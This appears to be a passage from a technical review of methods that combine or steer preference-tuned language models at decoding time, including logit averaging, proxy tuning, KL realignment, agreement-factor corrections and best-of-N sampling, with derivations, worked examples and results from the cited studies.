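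Razin and colleagues ran a controlled test with prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The preferred answers expressed agreement and the rejected ones disagreement, with four wordings of each. After training, both kinds of reward ranked these answers perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the answers, the explicit reward models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit rewards ranked only about 2% correctly, far worse than guessing.

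Razin and colleagues trace this to how training changes probabilities. Raising the probability of "yes" takes probability from other likely words, such as "certainly". Lowering the probability of "no" raises that of other ways to disagree. A paraphrase of a preferred answer can therefore lose reward while a paraphrase of a rejected one gains it. An explicit reward model avoids this because it computes its score from internal representations, which tend to be similar for sentences with similar meanings. Razin and colleagues prove that, for one-token answers and with the internal representations held fixed, an implicit reward never does better than chance on tokens absent from training.

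With realistic data, the gap was smaller and did not always favour the explicit models. Razin and colleagues trained the rewards on either general chat or mathematics, using six language models with one to eight billion parameters. The table shows how often each kind of reward ranked a pair of answers correctly. "Changed wording" means paraphrases and translations for the chat-trained rewards, and a different set of mathematics problems for the mathematics-trained ones.

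| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Changed wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Changed wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

A tuned model can contain a good reward even if it rarely writes the best answers itself. Razin and colleagues tested this with a graph problem whose solutions are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward identified the correct solution 99.3% of the time, although the model never produced one. Having to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them therefore probably doesn't explain why implicit rewards do worse.

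The weakness on unfamiliar wording could matter when models are combined, because a combined model writes text that none of its components would have written alone. If harmlessness tuning taught a model a few stock refusals, its log-ratio might penalize an equally safe refusal in the helpfulness model's words. Razin and colleagues did not test combinations, and their implicit rewards correspond to models tuned with DPO. The result may not carry over to models tuned with PPO, which trains a model on its own output using an explicit reward.

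*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) offers more favourable evidence. It reports a strong linear correlation between implicit rewards and the scores of explicit reward models. It also describes a test in which two models of three billion parameters generated text from π_i/π_ref^{1−α}, using only tokens that were reasonably likely under the tuned model. Setting α = 1 gives the tuned model alone, and a smaller α favours tokens with a higher implicit reward. Answers generated with α between 0 and 0.5 had higher explicit rewards than those with α near 1, and won more direct comparisons. Giving the implicit reward more weight than the tuned model does therefore improved the text, at least when unlikely tokens were excluded.

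### Multi-objective decoding

Multi-objective decoding (MOD), the method of Shi and colleagues, applies the rule with weights that sum to one and picks a token at each step instead of sampling. Given the text so far, y_{<t}, it chooses the token s that maximises

Π_i π_i(y_{<t}, s | x)^{w_i}.

The probability of the text so far contributes the same factor for every candidate s, so MOD picks the token with the highest weighted average of logits. The factor matters only in beam search, where it helps rank the several partial responses being kept.

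Shi and colleagues extend the method to models trained with other penalties. An f-divergence measures the distance between π and π_ref by

Σ_y π_ref(y) · f(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The usual KL penalty has f(t) = t log t. Maximising the expected reward minus β times this penalty, with the probabilities constrained to sum to one, gives

r_i = β f′(π_i/π_ref) + a constant for each prompt,

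where f′ is the derivative of f. As before, one can add these rewards with the chosen weights and invert f′ to find the combined distribution:

π_w = π_ref · (f′)⁻¹( Σ_i w_i f′(π_i/π_ref) − Z(x) ).

For the KL penalty, f′ is a logarithm plus a constant, and the formula reduces to the logit average. For other penalties, Z(x) sits inside the inverse function, where it can change which response scores highest. Z(x) is also impractical to compute, so MOD leaves it out. For penalties with f′(t) = (1 − t^{−a})/a, the resulting formula is the generalised mean with τ = −a. This is the harmonic mean when a = 1, which corresponds to the KL divergence taken in the opposite direction. The best way to average the models therefore depends on the penalty used to train them.

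Shi and colleagues justify leaving out Z(x) by changing the problem to finding the response most probable under the reference model among those whose weighted reward reaches some threshold. They prove that the response with the highest MOD score solves this problem for some threshold. If another response had at least the same reward and were more probable under π_ref, its MOD score would be higher, which is a contradiction.

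This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the threshold is the reward of whichever response MOD selects. The most probable response under the reference model alone also solves the problem if the threshold is set to that response's reward. The theorem rules out responses that have both lower reward and lower probability under the reference model than some alternative, but it doesn't show that the chosen response has the balance the user asked for. For the KL penalty, the derivation above is a better justification, because it shows that the highest-scoring response is the most probable one under the ideal combined model.

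#### Why the penalty matters

Recovering a reward from a tuned model only works if the penalty keeps enough information in the probabilities. Shi and colleagues show that f must be a barrier function, which is a function whose derivative is undefined at zero. For the usual penalties, the derivative falls without limit as a response's probability approaches zero, so the optimal model never gives zero probability to a response that the reference model allows. Both directions of the KL divergence meet this condition, but total variation and the chi-squared divergence do not.

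Their counterexample uses no penalty at all and four possible responses.

| Response | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Even average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| B | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The best model for reward 1 always answers A, and the best model for reward 2 always answers B. The best answer for the even average of the two rewards is D. Swapping the rewards of C and D leaves both tuned models unchanged but makes C the best compromise, so no method that uses only the tuned models can distinguish the two cases. Shi and colleagues prove that for any penalty that is not a barrier, and any method of combining or merging the models, there are cases where the loss is arbitrarily large.

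A KL penalty preserves the information. If the reference model gives the four responses equal probability and β = 1, the first tuned model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.474, 0.064, 0.174 and 0.288. The second has the same probabilities with A and B exchanged. Averaging their logits with equal weights gives D a probability of 0.355 and each of the others 0.215, so the compromise response becomes the most likely even though neither model ranked it first. If β is very small, however, both models give C and D almost no probability. In principle the information remains, but it depends on the ratio of two tiny probabilities, which real training is unlikely to get right.

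#### The effect of imperfect tuning

Shi and colleagues also bound the loss when the tuned models are not exactly optimal. Let p_i be the true optimum for reward i with KL strength β. Their theorem has two conditions, which must hold for every prompt and every model:

- log π_i(y | x) and log p_i(y | x) differ by at most L for every response y.
- KL(π_ref ‖ π_i) and KL(π_ref ‖ p_i) are both at most C.

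The KL divergence of the logit average from the optimal combined model is then at most 2 · exp(C) · L. In units of reward, the logit average therefore falls short of the best possible value of the weighted objective by at most 2β · exp(C) · L.

The factor exp(C) is unnecessary, so the condition on C can be dropped. Replacing each p_i by π_i changes the weighted average of the log-probabilities by at most L for any response, and therefore changes the logarithm of the normalising constant by at most L. The log-probability of each response under the combination then changes by at most 2L. The KL divergence is an average of these changes, so it is also at most 2L.

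The condition on L is the hardest to meet because it covers every possible response, including those that never came up in training. Errors also add up over the tokens of a response. An error of 0.01 per token, always in the same direction, makes L = 2 for a response of 200 tokens. The simpler bound then allows a KL divergence of 4, or a loss of 0.4 points of reward at β = 0.1. The theorem shows that small errors in the tuned models cause only small errors in the combination, but it can't show that a particular set of models is good enough.

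### Steering a different model

A log-ratio can also be added to the predictions of a model that took no part in the tuning. If π_B is any base model, then

π_B · (π_i/π_ref)^α

is, after normalising, the optimum for model i's implicit reward when π_B is the reference model and the KL strength is β/α. A developer can tune a small model and use the resulting ratio to steer a large one.

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) used such a ratio in *DEXPERTS*, before it was common to link these ratios to preference tuning. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2, the "expert", on non-toxic comments and another, the "anti-expert", on toxic ones. At each token, they subtracted the anti-expert's logits from the expert's, multiplied the difference by α, and added the result to the base model's logits. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of the expert's probability for a text to the anti-expert's is proportional to the odds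 that the text is non-toxic, so the method uses the log-odds of being non-toxic as its reward.

With α = 2, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts dropped from 52% to 13%. The non-toxic expert alone only reduced it to 46%, so most of the reduction came from the contrast with the toxic model. The smallest experts reduced it to 12%, about the same as the largest, but the text was less fluent. Liu, Sap and colleagues first discarded tokens that were unlikely under the base model, to keep the ratio from promoting nonsense. They also steered a version of GPT-3 through an interface that revealed only the 100 most likely tokens, which lowered its toxicity rate from 52% to 11%.

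*Proxy tuning* applies the same formula, with α = 1, to general instruction-following. In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) subtracted the logits of the untuned Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters (7B) from those of its tuned version, and added the difference to the logits of the untuned 70B model. The table compares the results with those of the 70B model that Meta tuned directly. The scores are the share of answers that a judge preferred to a baseline's, the share of arithmetic problems solved, and the share of answers to misleading questions that were both true and informative.

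| Model | Preferred answers | Arithmetic | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, tuned | 82.5% | 23.0% | 81.3% |
| 70B, untuned | 3.7% | 9.6% | 53.9% |
| 70B, proxy-tuned | 88.0% | 32.0% | 85.1% |
| 70B, tuned directly | 90.4% | 51.8% | 79.6% |

Averaged over five measures, proxy tuning closed 88% of the gap between the untuned and directly tuned models at 70B, and 91% at 13B. These averages overstate the method's benefit, because the small tuned model alone closes roughly three quarters of the 70B gap. In arithmetic, where size matters most, proxy tuning closed only about half the gap. But the proxy-tuned model beat the small tuned model on nearly every measure, and it also beat the directly tuned model on the misleading questions.

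The results for programming were worse. Liu, Han and colleagues used a 7B model further trained on code as the expert. On one benchmark, the expert alone solved 68.9% of the problems, against 65.7% for the proxy-tuned 13B model and 70.7% for the proxy-tuned 70B model. On another, the expert alone beat both proxy-tuned models. The formula also amounts to the small expert plus the difference between the large and small untuned models. Liu, Han and colleagues suggest that this difference, which reflects only general training, adds little once a model has specialised.

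Proxy tuning normally requires all the models to share a vocabulary. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes this requirement by converting each model's predictions into predictions of the next byte. With this method, a pair of one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models improved an untuned eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, and the combination also beat the small tuned model.

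#### Emulated fine-tuning

Mitchell and colleagues derived the formula from the reward view and called it *emulated fine-tuning*. They used it to separate what a model learns in pretraining from what it learns in tuning. Adding a small model's log-ratio to a large untuned model emulates large-scale pretraining with small-scale tuning, and swapping the sizes emulates the reverse. In tests on three families of models, with GPT-4 as the judge, larger-scale pretraining mainly made answers more factual, and larger-scale tuning mainly made them more helpful. Steering a large untuned model with a small model's log-ratio gave nearly 70% of the gain in factual accuracy that the large tuned model had over the small one.

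They also applied the method to two objectives. They tuned one 7B model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, and combined their implicit rewards with weights λ and 1 − λ. To steer the 70B base model π_B, the rule is

π_B · π_help^λ · π_safe^{1−λ} / π_ref,

where π_ref is the untuned 7B model. The weights sum to one, but π_ref doesn't drop out, because the model being steered is no longer the one from which tuning started. The developer therefore has to run four models. Varying λ gave a smooth range of trade-offs, and using the 70B base model improved helpfulness and harmlessness together compared with the 7B one. Shi and colleagues propose the same rule for any number of objectives, as a multi-objective form of proxy tuning.

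Mitchell and colleagues also worried about large ratios on unlikely tokens, so they tried switching off the large model's adjustment for tokens outside the small tuned model's most likely set. When the set covered 95% of the probability, factual errors fell slightly, from 0.300 per prompt without this filter to 0.289. When it covered 90% or 80%, errors rose to about 0.35.

### Changing the KL strength after training

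With a single tuned model and weight λ, the density-ratio rule becomes

π_ref^{1−λ} · π_1^λ.

Multiplying the reward by λ has the same effect as dividing the KL penalty by λ, so it gives the model that training with KL strength β/λ would produce. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses this to adjust how strongly a model is tuned without retraining it. At each token, the method adds λ times the tuned model's logits to (1 − λ) times the reference model's.

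In the three-token example, the helpfulness model gives token 3 a probability of 0.250. Setting λ = 0.5 lowers this to 0.163, and setting λ = 2 raises it to 0.471. At λ = 10 it is 0.997, so the model would output the token with the highest helpfulness reward almost every time.

Liu, Guo and colleagues used the task of summarizing Reddit posts to compare the method with retraining. They trained a model with β = 0.1, then compared its adjusted versions with models trained from scratch at KL strengths from 0.2 down to 0.01. A larger language model judged the summaries for 1,000 posts. The adjusted and retrained models generally performed alike, even at λ = 10, where the rule extrapolates far beyond the tuned model. In both cases, values of λ above one gave better summaries, so the original penalty had been too strong. The method is therefore useful for finding a good KL strength before a final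 training run.

In other tasks, large values of λ damaged the text. Liu, Guo and colleagues tuned a model to rewrite lists of arguments as prose without adding any claims. Near λ = 0 it invented arguments, and at λ = 2 it wrote an accurate summary. At λ = 5 it copied the arguments word for word and inserted stray characters. When they asked a chat model how to make a fake credit card, it refused at both λ = 1 and λ = 10, but ran words together at λ = 10. *DeRaDiff* (2026) applies the method to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps, and reports the most stable results for λ between 0 and 1.

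## Why combining token by token differs from combining whole responses

The density-ratio rule multiplies the probabilities that the models give to whole responses and normalises once, but practical decoders apply it to next-token probabilities and normalise at each step. Hamidieh and colleagues decode this way and note that it does not generally produce the same distribution. The difference comes from the repeated normalising, which discards a number at each step that measures how much the models disagreed there. Without it, multiplying token by token would give the same result as multiplying whole responses, because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

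### The agreement factor

Write h for the prompt and the text so far, and let the weights w_i sum to one. (If the rule includes the reference model, it counts as one more model, with weight one minus the sum of the others.) The token-level rule gives token v the probability

G(v | h) = Π_i π_i(v | h)^{w_i} / S(h),

where S(h) is the sum of the numerator over the vocabulary. To get the response-level probability of v, one has to add up the combined scores of all responses that begin with h followed by v. Each score is a product of three parts, one for h, one for v and one for the remaining text z. Only the last part varies between these responses, and its sum is

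F(h, v) = Σ_z Π_i π_i(z | h, v)^{w_i}.

The exact next-token probability is therefore

P(v | h) = G(v | h) · F(h, v) / Σ_u G(u | h) · F(h, u).

The agreement factor F measures how much the models will agree on what follows if v comes next. With non-negative weights, F equals one when all the models give the same probabilities to every continuation, and it approaches zero as they favour increasingly different ones. If the reference model has a negative weight, F can exceed one. The token-level rule leaves F out, which amounts to assuming it is the same for every candidate token.

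Computing each S(h) requires only the models' current predictions, but computing F requires summing over all possible continuations. Chan and colleagues point out that this sum has infinitely many terms, since text has no maximum length.

### A two-step example

Suppose we combine two models with equal weights, and each response is two tokens long. For the first token, both models give a and b probability 0.5 each. After a, model 1 gives c and d probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and model 2 gives them 0.1 and 0.9. After b, both models give c and d probability 0.5 each.

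| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Token-level rule | Response-level rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a c | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| a d | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| b c | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.3125 |
| b d | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.3125 |

The token-level rule picks a half the time, because the models agree on the first-token probabilities. The response-level rule picks it only 37.5% of the time, because it also accounts for how well the models agree on what follows. The agreement factor is √(0.9 · 0.1) + √(0.1 · 0.9) = 0.6 after a and 1 after b. Multiplying the first-token probabilities, both 0.5, by these factors gives 0.3 and 0.5, which normalise to 0.375 and 0.625. The token-level rule also computes the 0.6, as the normaliser S after a, but only after it has chosen a.

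The gap between the two rules widens when the models disagree more sharply or over more tokens. If the models give c and d probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 after a, in opposite orders, the factor drops to 0.2 and the response-level probability of a drops to 17%. If they instead disagree 0.9 to 0.1 on each of ten tokens after a, the factor is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006, and the response-level rule almost never picks a. The token-level rule still picks a half the time in both cases.

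A decoder that searches for the single best response can avoid part of the problem by leaving its scores unnormalised. The unnormalised scores of the four responses are 0.15, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.25, so a beam search that keeps both first tokens returns a response starting with b. Multi-objective decoding ranks partial responses by unnormalised scores of this kind. But a search that keeps only one partial response has to choose between a and b before it reaches the point where the models disagree.

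Averaging probabilities also gives different results at the two levels, as Daheim, Meister and colleagues (2025) note in *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* for averages over several versions of a model. Here the correction depends on the text so far rather than on possible continuations. The exact next-token probability under a response-level average is an average of the models' predictions, with each model's weight multiplied by the probability that model gave to the text so far. In the example, once a c has appeared, model 1's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.9 for any later tokens, whereas the token-level average keeps it at 0.5. This correction is easy to compute, and a developer can avoid it by picking one model at random and letting it write the whole response, a shortcut that isn't available for products.

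### An experiment with two prompts

Chan and colleagues use GPT-2, an early language model, to illustrate how multiplying probabilities token by token differs from multiplying them over whole responses. They gave it two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and treated the model under each prompt as a separate expert. The product of the two should favour physicists who are also authors. They generated 200 completions, each ending in a full stop, with a beam search guided by the token-level product. They scored each completion in two ways, by multiplying the experts' probabilities and normalising at each token, and by multiplying the probabilities the experts gave to the whole completion.

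The token-level scores gave too much weight to "a great guy." and too little to "Carl Sagan." compared with the response-level scores. Generic openings such as "a" and "my" are likely under both prompts, so the token-level product is high for them whatever comes next. To check which scores better captured the intended meaning, Chan and colleagues compared both with the probabilities under a third prompt, "My favorite physicist and author is". The correlation was 0.958 for the response-level scores and 0.090 for the token-level scores, which was not significantly different from zero (p = 0.24).

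The contrast is large, but it comes from one pair of prompts on one small model, and Chan and colleagues call it a toy experiment. The experts were not preference-tuned models, and the third prompt is only GPT-2's own version of the intended combination. The beam search may also have lowered the token-level correlation, because it selected completions with high token-level scores, and a narrow range of scores tends to weaken any correlation.

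Another limit comes from using a plain product, whose powers sum to two. This makes the agreement factor also depend on how predictable the continuation is. Suppose both prompts make "Sagan" almost certain after "Carl", and both allow the same 100 equally likely continuations after "a". The prompts agree perfectly in both cases, but the factor is about 1 after "Carl" and only 0.01 after "a". With an equal-weight logit average, it would be 1 after both. Some of the measured gap may therefore come from the doubled total weight. The density-ratio rule avoids this doubling because its powers, including the reference model's, always sum to one.

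### Log-ratios as advantages

Reinforcement learning explains what a tuned model's token probabilities leave out. Treat each token as a decision, and define the value V_i(h) of a partly written response as the best score on the tuning objective for reward i, meaning reward minus KL penalty, that any model could expect from finishing it. By the formula for the optimal model,

V_i(h) = β log E[exp(r_i/β)],

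where the expectation is over completions of h by the reference model. The value of a finished response is its reward.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, show that an optimally tuned model's log-ratio for a single token, multiplied by β, is the token's advantage. When the reward comes only at the end of the response, the advantage is the change in value that the token brings:

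β log[π_i(v | h)/π_ref(v | h)] = V_i(h, v) − V_i(h).

One example uses a summary of a Reddit post about a job interview. A second version of the summary changes the salary offer from 38k to 250k and the entry-level job to a management position. The log-ratios of a model tuned with DPO changed at the wrong words and stayed about the same elsewhere, although the model's training data compared only whole summaries. This is a qualitative result from a few examples, but it suggests that real log-ratios can behave like advantages.

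Each model's advantages assume that the response will go on to serve that model's own reward. A combined model will finish the response differently, so the value for the weighted reward is not the weighted sum of the separate values. The two differ by exactly the logarithm of the agreement factor:

V_w(h) = Σ_i w_i V_i(h) + β log F(h).

With non-negative weights that sum to one, log F is never positive, so adding the separate values is always optimistic.

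The two-step example fits this description if the reference model gives both options probability 0.5 at each step and β = 1. Reward 1 is then 0.59 for the response a c and −1.61 for a d, reward 2 is the reverse, and both rewards are zero for responses starting with b. Each model assigns a a value of zero, because that value assumes the model's own continuation, which is usually the token its reward favours. But the average of the two rewards is −0.51 whichever token follows a, so the true value of a is −0.51, the logarithm of 0.6. The token-level rule gives all four responses probability 0.25, as the reference model does, because the effects of the two models' tuning cancel out. The rule therefore doesn't make a less likely than b, even though a has a lower true value.

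The same reasoning applies to search. Rafailov and colleagues show that searching for the likeliest text under one optimally tuned model is equivalent to searching with its reward and value function, because the probability of a partial response already reflects the reward expected from the rest of it. In their test on Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, keeping five partial responses instead of one raised the summaries' win rate against the preferred human ones by 10–15%. Keeping more than five led to very long summaries and worse results. The equivalence fails for a combination of models, because the score of a partial response reflects how each model would continue it alone rather than how the combination would.

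Proxy tuning, which steers a large model with a small model's log-ratio, has a related problem. Rafailov and colleagues interpret it as adding the small model's advantages to the large model's predictions. But those advantages are defined for responses that the small tuned model finishes, and in proxy tuning the steered large model finishes them.

### Bounding the loss

Robotics researchers studied the same combination before language-model researchers did. In *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018) trained one policy per reward and averaged the policies' Q-functions, which estimate the future reward after each possible action. Their policies choose actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q), so averaging two Q-functions is the same as averaging two models' logits at each token.

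They bound the resulting loss in terms of the Rényi divergence of order one half,

D(p ‖ q) = −2 log Σ_v √(p(v) q(v)),

which is zero when two policies agree and infinite when they never choose the same action. For text with equal weights and β = 1, half of this divergence is −log S(h). The first step of the argument bounds the optimism of the averaged Q-functions. After a given token, it is at most the sum of the half-divergences along whichever continuation makes that sum largest. (The main statement of the result omits the factor of one half, which appears in the proof.) The second step averages this bound over the text that the combined policy writes and adds it up over the tokens.

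In the two-step example, the first bound is exact, at 0.51 after a and zero after b. The second limits the loss on the tuning objective to 0.26, while the true loss is 0.032. Haarnoja and colleagues themselves call the bound "likely quite loose", and it becomes useless for long text. Suppose every response has 200 tokens and the half-divergence is 0.01 at each step, regardless of the earlier tokens. The bound is then 199, although the true loss is zero because no choice of token leads to more disagreement than any other.

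Policies that spread their probability over many acceptable actions overlap more and so combine better. The divergence between two deterministic policies is infinite unless they are identical. For language models, this suggests that a small KL strength, which concentrates each model on a few answers, makes token-level combination less reliable.

Haarnoja and colleagues' experiments show that a simple average can work well when objectives are compatible. One simulated policy pushed a cylinder to a chosen horizontal position, and another pushed it to a chosen vertical position. Neither policy's objective depended on the other's coordinate. Their combination pushed the cylinder to the bottom-left target with an average error of 0.11, the same as a policy trained directly on both objectives. They also combined two robot arm policies, one for stacking Lego blocks and one for avoiding an obstacle.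 In ten trials each, the stacking policy always hit the obstacle and succeeded three times, the avoidance policy never stacked the blocks, and the combination succeeded every time without a collision.

### Learning the correction

Haarnoja and colleagues asked whether one could derive a correction for the averaged Q-functions. Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, found one. For two policies with weights b and 1 − b, they prove that the optimal Q-function for the combined reward is the weighted average of the separate Q-functions minus a correction C. In the notation for text, with β in place of their entropy weight and no discounting of later rewards, C satisfies

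C(h, v) = −β log Σ_u π_1(u | h, v)^b · π_2(u | h, v)^{1−b} · exp(−C(h, v, u)/β),

where u is the token after v. This is the recursion for −β log F, so C is the agreement factor in units of reward. After a in the two-step example, C is 0.51.

Hunt and colleagues tested the correction on tasks designed to make simple averaging fail. In one, a point moves around a plane with three kinds of target. The first gives 1 point on reward 1 and nothing on reward 2, the second does the reverse, and the third gives 0.75 on both. With equal weights, the third target is best. But both single-reward policies favor moving left and down at first, towards targets that score on only one reward, so their average does too. The corrected policy accounted for the later disagreement between them and moved up to the third target instead. It also found the shared target in tasks with a simulated robot arm and a four-legged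 "ant", where the simple average usually failed.

Averaging was not always worse. In a small grid world, it worked well when one policy favored going left and the other up, since a diagonal move served both. If they favored left and right instead, averaging didn't commit to either direction.

The correction requires only the policies and experience of the environment, not the original rewards. Because it depends on the weights, Hunt and colleagues trained a neural network that takes b as an input. They also tried learning C only for equal weights and multiplying it by 4b(1 − b) for other weights, which worked almost as well on every task except the moving point. In the two-step example with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, this shortcut gives a correction of 0.33 after a, close to the true 0.31. Hunt and colleagues warn that learning the correction becomes much harder with more than two policies.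 For text, the network would have to predict agreement from any partial response, much as the learned value functions in some reward-guided methods predict reward.

### When the gap vanishes

Multiplying the token-level probabilities along a response shows exactly what the normalising removes:

P(y | x) = G(y | x) · Π_t S(h_t) / Z(x),

where h_t is the prompt and the text before token t. The two distributions are identical when the product of the normalisers is the same for every response. This holds for one-token answers, when one model has all the weight, and when the models disagree only about the first token. Hamidieh and colleagues also mention the case in which the normalisers do not depend on the text the model has written.

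Even then, the responses must have equal lengths. If S is 0.99 at every step, the product is 0.605 for a response of 50 tokens and 0.134 for one of 200. The weight of the longer response relative to the shorter one is therefore about 4.5 times higher under the token-level rule than under the response-level rule. Any steady disagreement between the models biases the token-level rule towards longer responses in this way.

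A developer can estimate the gap by recording the sum of log S over each response, since the decoder already computes S at every step. If this sum varies by at most ε across all possible responses, the KL divergence of the token-level distribution from the response-level one is at most ε. A wide spread in a sample suggests that the two rules differ, but a narrow spread is weaker evidence that they agree, because the sample may miss rare responses. The developer can also use these sums to weight samples, correcting them towards the response-level distribution, as Chan and colleagues do with sequential Monte Carlo.

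### The counterpart in image generation

Combining diffusion models at each denoising step leaves out a similar term. Hamidieh and colleagues derive the exact prediction of the finished image under a combined reward. It is the weighted average of the separate models' predictions plus σ² ∇ log Z(x_t), where σ is the noise level and Z(x_t) measures how much the models agree about the finished image, given the noisy image x_t. They drop this last term, which would steer denoising towards images on which the models will agree. *DeRaDiff* makes a similar approximation when adjusting the KL strength of a single tuned model, and its errors were small: across 15 comparisons with models trained from scratch, an image-preference score differed by 0.00036 on average, about a quarter of the scores' standard deviation. Zhang, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with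 Multiple Objectives*, object that such omissions cause errors that are hard to quantify. They change the training objective so that each step maximises the advantage measured under the fixed pretrained model, minus a KL penalty. Because expected rewards under one fixed model are additive, combining the tuned models at each step is exactly optimal for this objective. However, this objective differs from the usual one in scoring each step as if the pretrained model would finish the image.

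## Sampling schemes that aim at the combined distribution over responses

Combining models token by token gives the wrong distribution over responses, but a developer can correct for this by drawing several responses and choosing among them. The methods differ in how they select responses and in whether they do so only after the responses are finished.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws responses from a distribution that is easy to sample, called the proposal, and then picks one, favouring responses the proposal produces too rarely. Let φ(y) be the combined score of a response before normalising, which for the logit average is Π_i π_i(y | x)^{w_i}, and let q(y) be its probability under the proposal. The developer draws M responses from q, gives each the weight φ(y)/q(y), and picks one with probability proportional to its weight. As M grows, the distribution of the chosen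 response approaches the response-level combination. The developer doesn't need to compute the normalising constant Z(x), because dividing every weight by it would leave the selection probabilities unchanged.

Any model that can generate text can serve as the proposal. The table shows the weights for three choices when the w_i sum to one.

| Proposal | Weight of a response | Models that run during generation |
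|---|---|---|
| Reference model | Π_i (π_i/π_ref)^{w_i} | The reference model |
| Tuned model 1 | Π_i π_i^{w_i} / π_1 | Tuned model 1 |
| Token-level combination | Π_t S(h_t) | All the tuned models |

With the first two proposals, the other models only score finished responses, which takes one pass per response. With the token-level combination, the weight is the product of the normalisers S that the decoder has already computed. In the two-step example, the token-level rule splits evenly between responses starting with a and those starting with b. Weighting them by 0.6 and 1 respectively gives a split that approaches the exact 37.5% and 62.5% as M grows. The chosen response starts with a in 44% of cases with two draws and 39% with ten.

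The proposal must give nonzero probability to every response that has nonzero probability under the target. Sampling settings that discard unlikely tokens can violate this condition, and reweighting cannot recover responses that are never sampled.

### Best-of-N and soft best-of-N

Best-of-N sampling draws N responses from one model, scores them, and returns the highest-scoring one. It needs only samples and scores, so it works even when an interface hides the generating model's probabilities. With several objectives, the score can be a weighted sum of reward-model scores or of tuned models' log-ratios.

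*REAR* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds a combined score from a single model by changing its prompt. The score is a weighted sum of the response's log-probability given the question alone, with weight 1 − λ, and its log-probability given the question and the user's stated preference, with weight λ. This is the logarithm of the density-ratio rule, with the preference in the prompt replacing tuning. With enough candidates, choosing the one with the highest score finds the most probable response under the combined distribution, rather than drawing a sample from it.

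The hunting question shows how best-of-N differs from ideal tuning. The plain list, the list with legal advice and the refusal have reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and harmlessness rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Best-of-4 returns a refusal if any of the four samples is one, and the plain list only if all four are plain lists. The probabilities therefore become 0.13, 0.53 and 0.34, with an average reward of 1.21 and a KL divergence of 0.52 from the reference model. An ideally tuned model reaches the same reward with a divergence of 0.47. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (Verdun et al., 2025) gives a similar example with three outcomes, in which best-of-N stays clearly below the best possible trade-off until N reaches about 50.

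Raising N also changes the distribution that best-of-N approximates. In *Sample, Don't Search*, Faria and Smith (2025) show that, if rewards are roughly normally distributed, best-of-N behaves like a model tuned with a KL strength, β, that falls as N grows. When rewards have a standard deviation of 1, their formula gives a β of about 0.73 for ten samples, 0.42 for a hundred and 0.32 for a thousand. Raising N therefore selects more strongly for high reward, including reward assigned by mistake, and Faria and Smith found that answers can get worse as N increases.

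Best-of-N can't return a response that the proposal never produces. If the proposal writes a suitable compromise once in a million responses, the developer needs about a million samples to expect one. The KL divergence of best-of-N from its proposal is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.8 for 16 samples and only 5.9 for a thousand.

The choice of proposal matters most when objectives conflict. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (Takakura, Wachi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which responses are numbers y between 0 and 1, and the two rewards are 1 − y² and 1 − (1 − y)². A model trained on the even average of the two rewards always answers 0.5, which scores 0.75 on both. Best-of-N cannot improve on this for a user who cares about only one reward, because all the candidates are the same. With best-of-2, the best model to sample from spreads its answers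 evenly between 0 and 1, and the chosen answer scores 0.83 on average on whichever reward the user selects. A compromise model is therefore a poor proposal for a developer who wants to serve many different weightings.

Soft best-of-N draws N candidates in the same way, but picks one with probability proportional to exp(r/β) instead of taking the highest-scoring one. This is importance sampling with the reference model as the proposal, so for a fixed β the output distribution approaches the ideal tuned model π_r as N grows. With a very small β, the method behaves like ordinary best-of-N, and with a very large β, it picks a candidate at random.

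Verdun and colleagues prove that the KL divergence of the ideal model from soft best-of-N is at most

log(1 + C/N),

where C is the variance of exp(r/β) under the reference model divided by its squared mean. The error therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/N, and they show that no faster rate is possible in general. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the divergence is also at most sinh²(1/(2β))/N. At β = 1, three samples are enough to bring this bound below 0.1. At β = 0.1, it takes about 55,000.

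Wang and colleagues extend the method to a weighted pool of language models and reward models, and the 1/N rate still holds. They draw candidates from one of the language models and subtract one from the weight on that model's log-probability in the score, because the sampling has already counted it once. For example, to sample from an equal logit average of a helpfulness and a harmlessness model, a developer could draw candidates from the helpfulness model and pick one with probability proportional to √(π_harmless/π_helpful).

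### Why the number of samples can grow exponentially

The constant in the 1/N rate can be enormous for long responses. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that accurate estimates require about exp(L) samples, where L is the KL divergence of the target from the proposal.

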